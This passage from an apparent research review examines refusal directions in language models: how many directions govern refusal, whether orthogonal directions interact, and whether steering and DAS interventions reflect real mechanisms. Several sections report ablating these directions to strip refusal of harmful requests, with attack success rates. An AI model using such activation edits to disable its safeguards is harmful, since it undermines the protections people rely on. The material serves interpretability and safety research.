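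The apparent need for several directions could also come from an imprecise first direction. If a single direction u controls refusal, ablating several orthogonal directions removes a fraction of the component along u equal to the sum of their squared cosines with u. For three directions with cosines of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, ablating the first removes 49% of the component and ablating all three removes 99%. The later directions would seem necessary because each captures part of the signal that the first one missed, but each would induce refusal only weakly.

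If this explanation is right, a gradient search for one direction should have found u itself, but the direction it found had only a limited effect in Qwen3 8B. However, Winninger ran the search with the models' written reasoning turned off, and a direction trained that way may not be the best one when the model reasons first.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the number of directions needed more carefully. For a subspace with k dimensions, they measure two scores. S_add(k) is the share of responses that show the behaviour after an addition, and S_abl(k) is the share that do not show it after an ablation. Only coherent responses count towards either score. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if both scores meet these conditions:

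- **Before t:** S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k below t, so more directions give at least as much control.
- **From t onwards:** S(k) ≈ S(t), so further directions add little.

Control at t also has to be reliable. Otherwise, a set of useless directions would meet both conditions, because its scores would not change.

Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They used three methods to extract directions from the differences within 200 pairs of activations. K-means groups the differences into k clusters and takes the average of each, so with one cluster it is the same as DIM. The other two methods were principal component analysis and singular value decomposition (SVD), which is similar but doesn't subtract the mean first.

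For refusal of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models. Adding it induced refusal almost as well as adding several, and ablating it suppressed refusal even when the prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests. More than one such direction worked, as Wollschläger and colleagues had also found. K-means, SVD and principal component analysis all gave effective directions in Qwen2.5 3B, but principal component analysis did not in Llama 3.1 8B. It is the only one of the three methods that subtracts the mean difference, which Im and Li blamed for its poor results elsewhere.

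The test for saturation was incomplete in Qwen2.5 3B. Ablating three or five directions made responses less coherent, which lowered the score. The result therefore can't show whether the extra directions would have added control if responses had stayed coherent.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to harm, where the prompt tells the model to decline every request. They computed directions for these refusals from refusing and helpful responses to the same harmless questions. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In Llama 3.1 8B, the K-means directions stopped improving after three dimensions, and ablation had little effect in any of the four test settings. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablation changed refusals but made many responses incoherent. Ablating the directions for refusing harmful requests also did little to stop refusals that the prompt had ordered.

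The successful result is stronger evidence than the failed one, because a single working direction shows that one dimension suffices, while the failure of five extracted directions doesn't rule out other five-dimensional subspaces. For instructed refusals, Wang and colleagues took the activations at the end of the response, when the model had already refused or complied. The differences there may reflect the text the model had just written more than whatever made it refuse. A gradient search for directions that change the decision would better test whether five dimensions are too few.

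### Counting dimensions without an intervention

Some studies count the dimensions in which activations vary, which is a different quantity again. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, uses the participation ratio. If v₁, v₂, … are the variances of the activations along their principal components, it is

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 for ten equal variances, but 3.6 for one variance of 9 and nine of 1. At the last token before the answer, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. In one of them, OLMo-3 7B, the activations varied in about 15 dimensions by this measure, but ablating a single direction still reduced the refusal rate from 25% to 0. The test was fairly easy, since the unedited model's refusal rate was already low.

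*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones, which suggests that ablating only a few directions may miss part of what produces mistaken refusals. But the wrongly refused requests may simply be more varied, and variation between topics adds components whether or not those components affect the decision to refuse.

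### Why the results disagree

Differences between models probably explain most of the disagreement about whether one direction is enough. Winninger found one direction insufficient in two reasoning models, while Wang and colleagues found it sufficient in two models that do not write out their reasoning. One direction also had a large effect in Qwen2.5 7B, the non-reasoning model that Winninger tested.

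Training data could create such differences. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and traced its refusal direction to what the model learned from the first token of refusals in its training data. When those refusals begin in the same few ways, training concentrates its changes in a few dimensions. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings could spread the changes over more dimensions and make refusal harder to remove by ablation. If this holds for larger models, the number of directions needed depends partly on how developers write the training refusals.

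The count also depends on how the researcher finds the directions. In Qwen3 4B, going from one direction to five raised the ASR by 40 percentage points with the kernel method but by only 4 with the cone search. The cone search trains every basis vector to control refusal alone, so its vectors may largely duplicate one another. The kernel method doesn't require this, so its later directions can capture what the first one missed. The choice of example requests also affects the count. Winninger found that requests in four languages produced activations spanning a larger subspace than requests in English alone, so some of the extra directions could reflect language. Refusals for different reasons can also have different directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports for 11 categories, so a broader set of requests may need more directions.

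The number of directions can depend on the criterion, even for the same data. In Qwen3 8B, adding one direction induced refusal about as well as adding more, while the effect of ablation was still growing at five directions. The steering dimensionality would be one by addition alone and at least five by ablation alone. Wang and colleagues' definition requires both scores to level off, so this model would not count as one-dimensional.

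Finally, the two studies define success differently. Wang and colleagues count an ablation as successful if the response is coherent and does not refuse, even if it is wrong or unhelpful. Winninger counts it only if the model agrees to answer and gives harmful information. A vague but willing answer therefore counts as a success only for Wang and colleagues, which makes a single direction look more effective in their study. Winninger also used two judge models, which agreed on only 84% of responses. That much disagreement makes small differences inconclusive, such as the change from 77% to 75% in Qwen2.5 7B, but it can't account for a rise from 20% to 73% in Qwen3 8B.

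## Tests of whether directions act independently

A concept cone contains many directions that control refusal, but they could all work through one mechanism. To find out, researchers can change the activation along one direction and check whether its component along another changes too. Ablating a direction leaves the components along orthogonal directions unchanged at the layer where the edit takes place, but later layers take the edited activation as input and may change those components. Orthogonality therefore doesn't guarantee that two directions won't interfere, though researchers often treat it as a sign that they won't.

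### Orthogonal directions that interact

Take a toy network with two orthogonal directions, r₁ and r₂. Its second layer reads the component along r₁ and adds the result along r₂:

x′ = x + ReLU(r₁ᵀx)·r₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the first layer produces a component of 2 along r₁ and 1 along r₂:

| Edit after the first layer | Along r₁ | Along r₂ | Along r₂ after the second layer |
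|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| r₁ ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₂ ablated | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ablating r₁ removes two thirds of the final component along r₂, even though the two directions are at right angles, because a layer uses the component along r₁ to compute what it adds along r₂. Ablating r₂ doesn't affect the component along r₁, which stays at 2. The ReLU isn't essential, since a linear layer that added (r₁ᵀx)·r₂ would give the same numbers.

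Real models seem to contain pairs of directions that have low cosine similarity but do not act independently. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model, the direction for harmfulness has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the downstream direction for refusal, yet the model's refusals still track harmfulness. The evidence in GPT-OSS is correlational, but in OLMo it comes from interventions.

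### What the ordinary dot product leaves out

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) question whether a right angle between two directions is meaningful. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. For example, language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The training objective doesn't require separable concepts to have orthogonal directions.

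A language model computes its next-word probabilities only from the dot products λᵀγ between its final activation, λ, and each word's vector, γ. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, leaves these products and therefore the predictions unchanged, but it can change the angles between vectors.

For example, let two concepts have the word directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the activation be (2, 3), so the dot products are 2 and 3. Suppose the matrix A leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). The matching change turns the activation into (2, 1). The dot products and the training loss stay the same, but the cosine similarity of the two word directions rises from 0 to 0.71. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as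 the same.

In practice, training may still tend to produce orthogonal directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient descent can reach solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal, even though the objective doesn't require this. Park and colleagues compared 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, and found that the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in Llama 2 7B, where most separable concepts were close to orthogonal. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning.

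Park and colleagues propose a different product, aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b, which rescales the space so that word vectors vary equally in every direction. It gave sensible results in both models. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that this rescaling makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, including joy and sadness, categories of random words, and word vectors from an untrained model. The measure does pick up some structure, since Park and colleagues got larger values between related concepts, such as different verb forms. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses values near 0 as evidence of separability, but this evidence is weak because almost all pairs give such values.

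The theory covers concepts that single words can express, at the model's final layer, so it applies to refusal directions in middle layers only by analogy. Still, one result carries over well. A steering vector does not change a separable concept if it is orthogonal to the direction used to read out that concept, which may differ from the direction one would add to change it. In the toy network, r₁ is orthogonal to r₂ but is the direction that the second layer reads.

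Orthogonality can still be a useful guide for combining steering vectors. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) added vectors for three attributes, including language and conciseness. Attributes with nearly orthogonal vectors did not overwrite one another.

### Ablating one direction and tracking another

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether orthogonal refusal directions interact. They used gradient search to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means (DIM) direction. They then ran Gemma 2 2B on 128 harmful instructions with no edit, with DIM ablated, and with the learned direction ablated. At every layer, they recorded the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and each direction they had not ablated.

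Ablating the learned direction weakened the expression of DIM in the later layers, and ablating DIM weakened the learned direction. The two directions are therefore not independent, because ablating one would otherwise have left the other's cosine similarity unchanged at every layer. On a larger set of requests, ablating orthogonal refusal directions also strongly affected DIM in two further models.

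Some of this interaction may result from the change in behaviour. Once an ablation stops the model from refusing, later activity that reflects the decision to refuse should fall too. The experiment therefore shows that the two directions are connected somewhere in the network, but not whether the connection comes before or after the decision.

### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues then defined a stricter property. Let x₋ᵥ be the activation in a run with v ablated, and x₋ᵣ the activation in a run with r ablated. The two directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

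cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

The ablated runs remove the direction at each layer in turn, so the definition also counts influences that build up gradually. To find such directions, they added a penalty to the loss of Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO):

L_ind = average over layers of [cos(x, r) − cos(x₋ᵥ, r)]² + [cos(x, v) − cos(x₋ᵣ, v)]²

Here v is a direction they already have, such as DIM, and the search adjusts r. With several existing directions, the penalties add up.

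To illustrate the penalty, we can add a third number, 10, to the toy network's activation to represent everything else the activation contains. After the second layer, the activation is (2, 3, 10), and its cosine with r₂ is 0.28. Ablating r₁ changes the activation to (0, 1, 10) and lowers this cosine to 0.10. Ablating r₂ only changes the cosine with r₁ from 0.19 to 0.20. The penalty at this layer is about 0.033, nearly all of it from the effect of r₁ on r₂. The formula has separate terms for the effect of r₁ on r₂ and the effect of r₂ on r₁, so either effect alone can raise the loss.

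The penalty covers only the first 90% of layers, because applying it to the later layers constrained the model's output too much. This makes sense because two directions that both control refusal must eventually affect the same words, so they can't stay separate all the way to the output.

### Several independent directions

The search found a direction that controls refusal and is almost independent of DIM. Wollschläger and colleagues then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of DIM and of all the earlier ones. Because results varied a lot between runs, they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that worked best on validation data. This gave them five directions.

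Ablating these directions had a clearly larger effect on refusal than ablating random vectors, but each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. Ablating the first gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 36%, compared with 53% to 80% for the DIM direction, depending on the model. The decline could mean that models have only a few independent refusal directions, or that the search gets harder as constraints accumulate. The variation between runs makes the second explanation quite plausible. Changes to the input text can also shift activations along one of these directions, so it can be manipulated without editing activations directly.

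Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The ASR rose with each added direction and exceeded that of DIM once four were ablated, but further directions added little. Ablating several DIM directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that several distinct mechanisms drive it.

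### Separate signals or separate mechanisms?

Directions can be representationally independent and still feed one mechanism. In a second toy network, a later layer adds the two components together and writes the result along a third direction, w, which is orthogonal to both:

x′ = x + ReLU(r₁ᵀx + r₂ᵀx − 4)·w

The model refuses whenever the component along w is above 0. The table gives that component for two requests:

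| Components along r₁ and r₂ | No edit | r₁ ablated | r₂ ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

This network has only one refusal mechanism, which receives two signals. Ablating either direction never changes the component along the other. Ablating either one stops the first refusal, but only ablating both stops the second. Both directions therefore control refusal, and they control it better together, as in Gemma 2 2B, even though they act through the same mechanism.

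The effects of single ablations fit this picture better than one in which several mechanisms can each trigger refusal of the same request, because removing one mechanism would then leave the others to produce the refusal. Separate mechanisms could still explain the results if they handled different requests, so comparing which requests each ablation affects would help.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested two directions in Gemma 2 9B, one computed from harmful requests and the other from self-reference requests, which concern the model itself. The directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Ablating the first mainly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and ablating the second mainly reduced refusals of self-reference requests. These results are evidence that the directions act independently, but they would also occur if the model had two detectors connected to one shared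 step that produces refusals.

There is some direct evidence for a shared step. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that suppressing features for harm weakened the refusal features downstream and made refusal less likely. In the Llama model tested, suppressing features specific to one kind of harm had little effect by itself, while suppressing features common to all kinds of harm blocked refusal effectively.

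The independence result counts against the idea that refusal depends on DIM alone. Ablating the independent directions one at a time leaves DIM nearly unchanged. If ablating them together also leaves it unchanged, then refusal stops while DIM is still at its normal strength, whereas the model would still refuse if refusal depended only on DIM. The result therefore strongly supports the more modest conclusion that several separately adjustable signals contribute to the decision, at least in Gemma 2 2B.

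The cosine is an imperfect measure because it depends on the length of the whole activation as well as on the component of interest. If the first toy network lacked the third number, ablating r₁ would cut the component along r₂ from 3 to 1 but raise the cosine from 0.83 to 1, because nothing else would be left in the activation. Real activations contain many other components, so this distortion is probably small, but measuring the component directly would avoid it.

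The published comparisons also cover only the last token of the prompt, but attention can carry an influence from one token to another. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate one for refusal at a token after it. Two directions could appear independent at one token but interact at another, or interact only once the model has started its answer.

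Finally, the shared training targets may favour directions that lead to the same later step, since every search rewards the same answers.

### Directions learned in safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found several refusal-related directions at about the same time by a different route. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests that arrive in disguise, for example as fiction or role play. They then compared activations before and after this training and fitted a linear map, W, to the change:

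activation after training ≈ Wx + b

Singular value decomposition of W − I, where I is the identity map, gave orthogonal directions ordered by how much of the change each accounts for.

One dominant direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing it at layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. The smaller directions were more specialised. Removing one of them at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one type of disguised request but did not change how it handled the other types.

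Pan and colleagues also estimated how much directions at layer 14 contribute to the dominant direction at layer 25. The dominant direction at layer 14 scored 0.52. Three of the smaller ones scored −0.11, 0.09 and 0.09, so two promote the dominant direction at layer 25 and one suppresses it. Although the decomposition makes these directions orthogonal, they are not independent.

Wollschläger and colleagues cite this study as further evidence for independent refusal directions. The study supports the claim that refusal involves several directions, but the structure it describes is closer to the second toy network, in which specialised signals feed a common direction, than to a set of separate mechanisms.

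One of the study's interventions is harder to interpret. Removing most of the smaller directions together, while keeping the dominant one, made the model refuse less often. It also shifted activations along the dominant direction, away from their usual values for harmful requests but even further from the values for harmless ones. The model may therefore have refused less often because the edit produced unusual activations, rather than because it now represented the requests as harmless.

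### Testing the order of two edits

Two directions may also be independent if editing along both has the same combined effect in either order. Shi (2026) tested this in *Rule vs. Consequence*, using moral questions in Qwen2.5 7B. One direction tracked whether a question appealed to a rule or to consequences, and the other tracked whether the judgment was permissive or prohibitive. The components along the two directions were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

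Shi added one direction at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapped the two directions. Each time, Shi measured how strongly the model preferred answers such as "acceptable" to answers such as "unacceptable". Over 30 examples, the results for the two orders differed by 0.719 on average. For 100 pairs of random directions, the mean difference was 0.915, with a standard deviation of 0.134. Shi concludes that order matters significantly less for the learned directions than for random pairs, and reports p < 0.0001.

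The evidence is much weaker than the reported p-value implies. The observed value falls at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, so about eight of the 100 depended on order even less, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. Ranking one result among 100 random pairs can't give a p-value below about 0.01, so the reported figure must come from a different calculation. The effect of order also wasn't negligible compared with the effect of adding the first direction alone, which shifted the same measure by 0.6 to 2.9 on average, depending on the type of question.

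One consideration favours Shi's interpretation. The learned direction for the type of appeal moved the model's answers about 2.3 times as far as random directions did, so one might have expected a larger difference between the two orders, but the difference was smaller.

Swapping the two directions also changes the layer where each one is added, so the test can't separate the effect of order from the effect of layer. Suppose the first direction shifts the answer by 2 when added at layer 5 and by 1 at layer 10, while the second shifts it by 1 at either layer. If the effects add up, the total shift is 2 + 1 = 3 when the first direction is added first, and 1 + 1 = 2 when it is added second. The difference would suggest an interaction where there is none. A better test would keep each direction at its own layer and compare the effect of adding both with the sum of their separate effects.

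## What a successful intervention does not prove

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which a researcher edits activations along a direction and the model's output changes as intended. This shows that the edit has a causal effect, but the model may not rely on that direction when nobody is editing it. Several papers explain how this can happen.

### Directions that the output ignores

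Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't single out one steering vector. For a small push, the output scores change roughly in proportion to it:

o(x + αv) ≈ o(x) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output score changes with each number in the activation. Suppose the output ignores some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

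J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector makes no difference. The same goes for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. For instance, if the output reads only the first two of three numbers, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) steer equally well, although their cosine similarity is only 0.04.

The algebra is right, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on the output for any prompt, and J differs from prompt to prompt. If the second number is the only one that does not affect the output on one prompt, and the third is the only one on another, then no direction is without effect on both. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the directions with no effect overlap across prompts, but do not measure whether they do.

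There is some reason to doubt that any direction in the residual stream has no effect at all on the output. J has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary is many times larger than the number of entries in an activation, so its shape alone doesn't force it to map any direction to zero. Anything added to the residual stream also reaches the output directly unless a later layer cancels it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 8 and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected. More plausibly, the output responds only slightly to many directions, which would still prevent an ordinary behavioural test from distinguishing two vectors that differ only along those directions.

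Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most of activation space consists of directions that don't affect the output. Instead of computing J, they recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions with appreciable variance, which came to between 57 and 139 out of several thousand. However, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would find a large "null space" in any model of this size. A direction with low variance can also still affect the output, as Cai and colleagues' trained vectors showed.

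This argument applies only to adding a vector to the activation. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction, and that component depends on the whole direction, including any part that has no effect when added. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers. Ablating (1, 0) always sets that number to 0. Ablating (0.8, 0.6) changes it to 0.36 if the activation is (5, 3), but to 3.24 if the activation is (5, −3). Ablation can therefore distinguish vectors that have the same effect when added. The ambiguity is also smaller for Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO), which fixes the length of the added vector. Any part without an effect leaves less length for the part with one, so the optimization favours removing it.

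### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They computed a difference-in-means (DIM) vector for each trait at the middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. They added a random vector of length 1 at a right angle to the steering vector and compared the results on 100 new prompts. Classifiers scored how strongly each response showed the trait.

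Adding a random vector made little difference. With ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, only slightly above the 0.11 or so expected from sampling noise alone with 100 independent responses per condition.

This result is hard to interpret because the paper does not report the steering vector's length. If the length was 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, and nobody would expect the behaviour to change. If the length was 1, the similarity falls to 0.71 and the result is much more interesting.

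In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the random vector as long as the steering vector and compared the next-token scores directly. Adding the random vector moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as adding the steering vector did, whereas a direction the model ignored would not have moved them at all. The comparison they stress divides the movement caused by the random vector by the distance between the scores under the steering vector and those under a random vector of the same length, which gives ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 lengths apart, so a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower mainly because the steering vector had a larger effect on it.

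It is also unclear how much the vectors steered the traits, because Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores at several strengths but give no effect size for steered against unsteered text. They compared each DIM vector with the first principal component of the same activations and found similar trait scores, with effect sizes of at most about 0.25 for the difference. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed largely in opposite directions. Such vectors can in principle have the same effect, but their scores would also be similar if neither changed sentiment much.

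The equivalence also failed in some cases. When the researchers repeated the comparison on different kinds of prompts, effect sizes for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to compute the vectors. They attributed this to noisy classifiers. If the classifiers are that noisy, the small differences elsewhere are less informative too.

The general argument is more convincing than these experiments. Concept cones already show that quite different directions can control the same behaviour, so we shouldn't expect a behavioural test to identify a unique direction.

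### Combining two parts that do nothing alone

A learned direction can also work by joining two parts that the model never uses together. Makelov and colleagues found this problem in interchange interventions, which replace part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. If x is the activation for the base input and y the activation for the source input, the interchange along a direction v gives

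x′ = x + (vᵀy − vᵀx)v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradients to find a direction v, or a subspace with several dimensions, along which an interchange makes the output follow the source input. It keeps the model's weights frozen and trains only the direction or subspace.

An interchange only has an effect if the two inputs differ along v and the output responds to changes along v. Makelov and colleagues point out that different parts of v can meet these two conditions. In an activation with two numbers, let the first differ between inputs but have no effect on the output. Let the second determine the output but be 0 on every input. Take x = (1, 0) and y = (5, 0), and use the direction that contains both parts equally, v = (0.71, 0.71):

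| What the interchange copies | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (5, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along v | (3, 2) | 2 |
| The whole activation | (5, 0) | 0 |

The inputs differ by 4 in the first number, and so by 2.83 along v. Adding 2.83v raises both numbers by 2. This changes the output, which depends only on the second number, even though the inputs differ only in the first. In general, if v has weights a and b on the two numbers, the output changes by ab times the difference between the inputs. Because a² + b² = 1, the change is largest when the weights are equal, and it is then half the difference. DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, so it can favour such mixtures.

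Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. In sentences where, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something over, the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction that carries which of the two names comes first, searching in two places after the model has computed this. The first was inside the MLP of layer 8. Its 3,072 activations reach the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. The second was the residual stream after layer 8, where they treated any part that the three name-copying attention heads do not read as ignored.

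In the table, the shift is the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, as a share of the original preference. A shift above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the interchange copies | Shift | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
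| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, whereas the residual-stream direction hardly depends on its own ignored part. Copying the entire MLP activation has a slight opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones. This is their most persuasive result, because random weights contain nothing learned about names.

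They recommend searching in the residual stream, because all the information earlier layers compute about a token has to pass through it. They also recommend tests other than measuring the effect on the output. RDO and most contrastive methods edit the residual stream. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because activations there can also vary along directions that affect the output only weakly.

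### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* against the word "illusion". They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. They mainly argue that the test of removing the ignored part of a direction also rejects directions that everyone considers genuine.

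This example uses a toy network from the original paper that turns an input number x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so copying it should count as a faithful intervention, and copying the mixture of the first and second numbers should count as an illusion. The table gives the output when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The 1.8 is from the reply, and the other edited values are calculated the same way.

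| Direction | Full direction | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed, rest rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third number, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixture, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Removing the ignored part without rescaling reduces the genuine direction's effect even more than the mixture's, while rescaling preserves the full effect of both. The test can't distinguish them here because the output depends on only one direction, and removing the ignored part of any vector leaves only a component along that direction. A real MLP has hundreds of outputs, so the test can be informative there, but the example shows that a genuine direction may well have a large ignored part. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the toy network's hidden numbers swaps the roles of the two directions. Calling one of them an illusion therefore requires some other reason to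 treat particular neurons or layers as meaningful units.

In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of predictions, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that the shift measure can be misleading, since an intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50% without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three components with shifts of this size would together change the prediction. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return one answer. This objection seems right, and it applies to any search whose results are not tested on new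 examples.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree on whether an effect that appears only under intervention reveals something about the model. Such an effect does show something the model's weights can do. But a part that never varies on ordinary text can't explain how the model produces the behaviour on that text.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes this problem measurable by comparing each learned interchange with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the same place from the source run. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. If copying one direction has a larger effect than copying the entire activation, the excess needs an explanation.

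The explanation is mostly geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning that the output is treated as linear in the activation, an interchange along a unit vector d has the effect

e(d) = (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

The effects of copying each direction in any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to wᵀΔ, the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the remaining directions together have the opposite effect on the output.

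In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two numbers, so w = (1, 1):

| What the interchange copies | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction of the difference, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between Δ and w, (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| The direction perpendicular to it, (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

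The halfway direction does better than the real difference because it raises the second number by 0.35, even though the second number is the same for both inputs. With w = (0, 1), the whole activation has no effect and the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the equal mixture that Makelov and colleagues described, so the illusion is the extreme case of a more general inflation.

When all inputs share one output gradient, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between w and the average difference. Relative to the whole activation, it is

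½(1 + 1/cos θ)

On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last activation before the output. At that angle, the formula gives a single direction a maximum effect of 3.3 times that of the whole. Predictions of this maximum, computed before any training, had a median error of 2% to 6%, depending on the model.

### The effect of changing the objective

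CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 mostly grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how strongly their interchanges change the output, and DAS ranked first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided DAS's published scores by those of whole-state patching and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. They also found that the released code swapped two sets of token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they fixed this and retrained DAS at five model sizes, it still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19. The other methods, which do not train on the output, mostly scored near or below whole-state patching.

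They then ran their own experiments on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, copying the whole activation must have the same effect as changing the whole input, an effect they call T. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median effect ranged from 1.6T to 3.0T across models.

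Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even after the intervention's effect has reached T, the effect of the real change of input. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore replaced it with a squared error that is lowest when the effect equals T. With the same data and starting directions, the trained effect was then a median of 3% from T. Since they changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the objective caused most of the excess.

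Another possible explanation is that some CausalGym sentence pairs differ in the noun itself as well as in whether it is singular or plural. If the change of noun pushed the output the other way, copying the whole activation would understate the effect of number. But on pairs that differed only in number, cross-entropy DAS still reached between 1.2T and 2.1T.

The reference differs from place to place within the network. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. For example, in Qwen2.5 0.5B, copying the whole activation of one verb in a movie review at layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T on the sentiment, compared with 0.86T for the DAS direction.

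Much of this excess came from changes in attention, since holding attention at its unedited values removed 58% of the total excess. The learned edit could make the last token attend more to the edited token, which copying the natural activation did not do. Changing the target again made a large difference. Edits learned with a squared error aimed at the whole-state effect at each place came close to that effect, while those aimed at T overshot.

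Copying along an untrained direction can also have a larger effect than copying whole activations. Copying along the mean difference had 0.88 times the total effect of copying whole activations, and copying along the average gradient had 0.93 times, but copying along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

When an intervention's effect is inflated, its size is poor evidence for the direction, but the direction can still be right. Intervening on the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 had a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), yet the direction passed their other tests. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying heads are most sensitive to.

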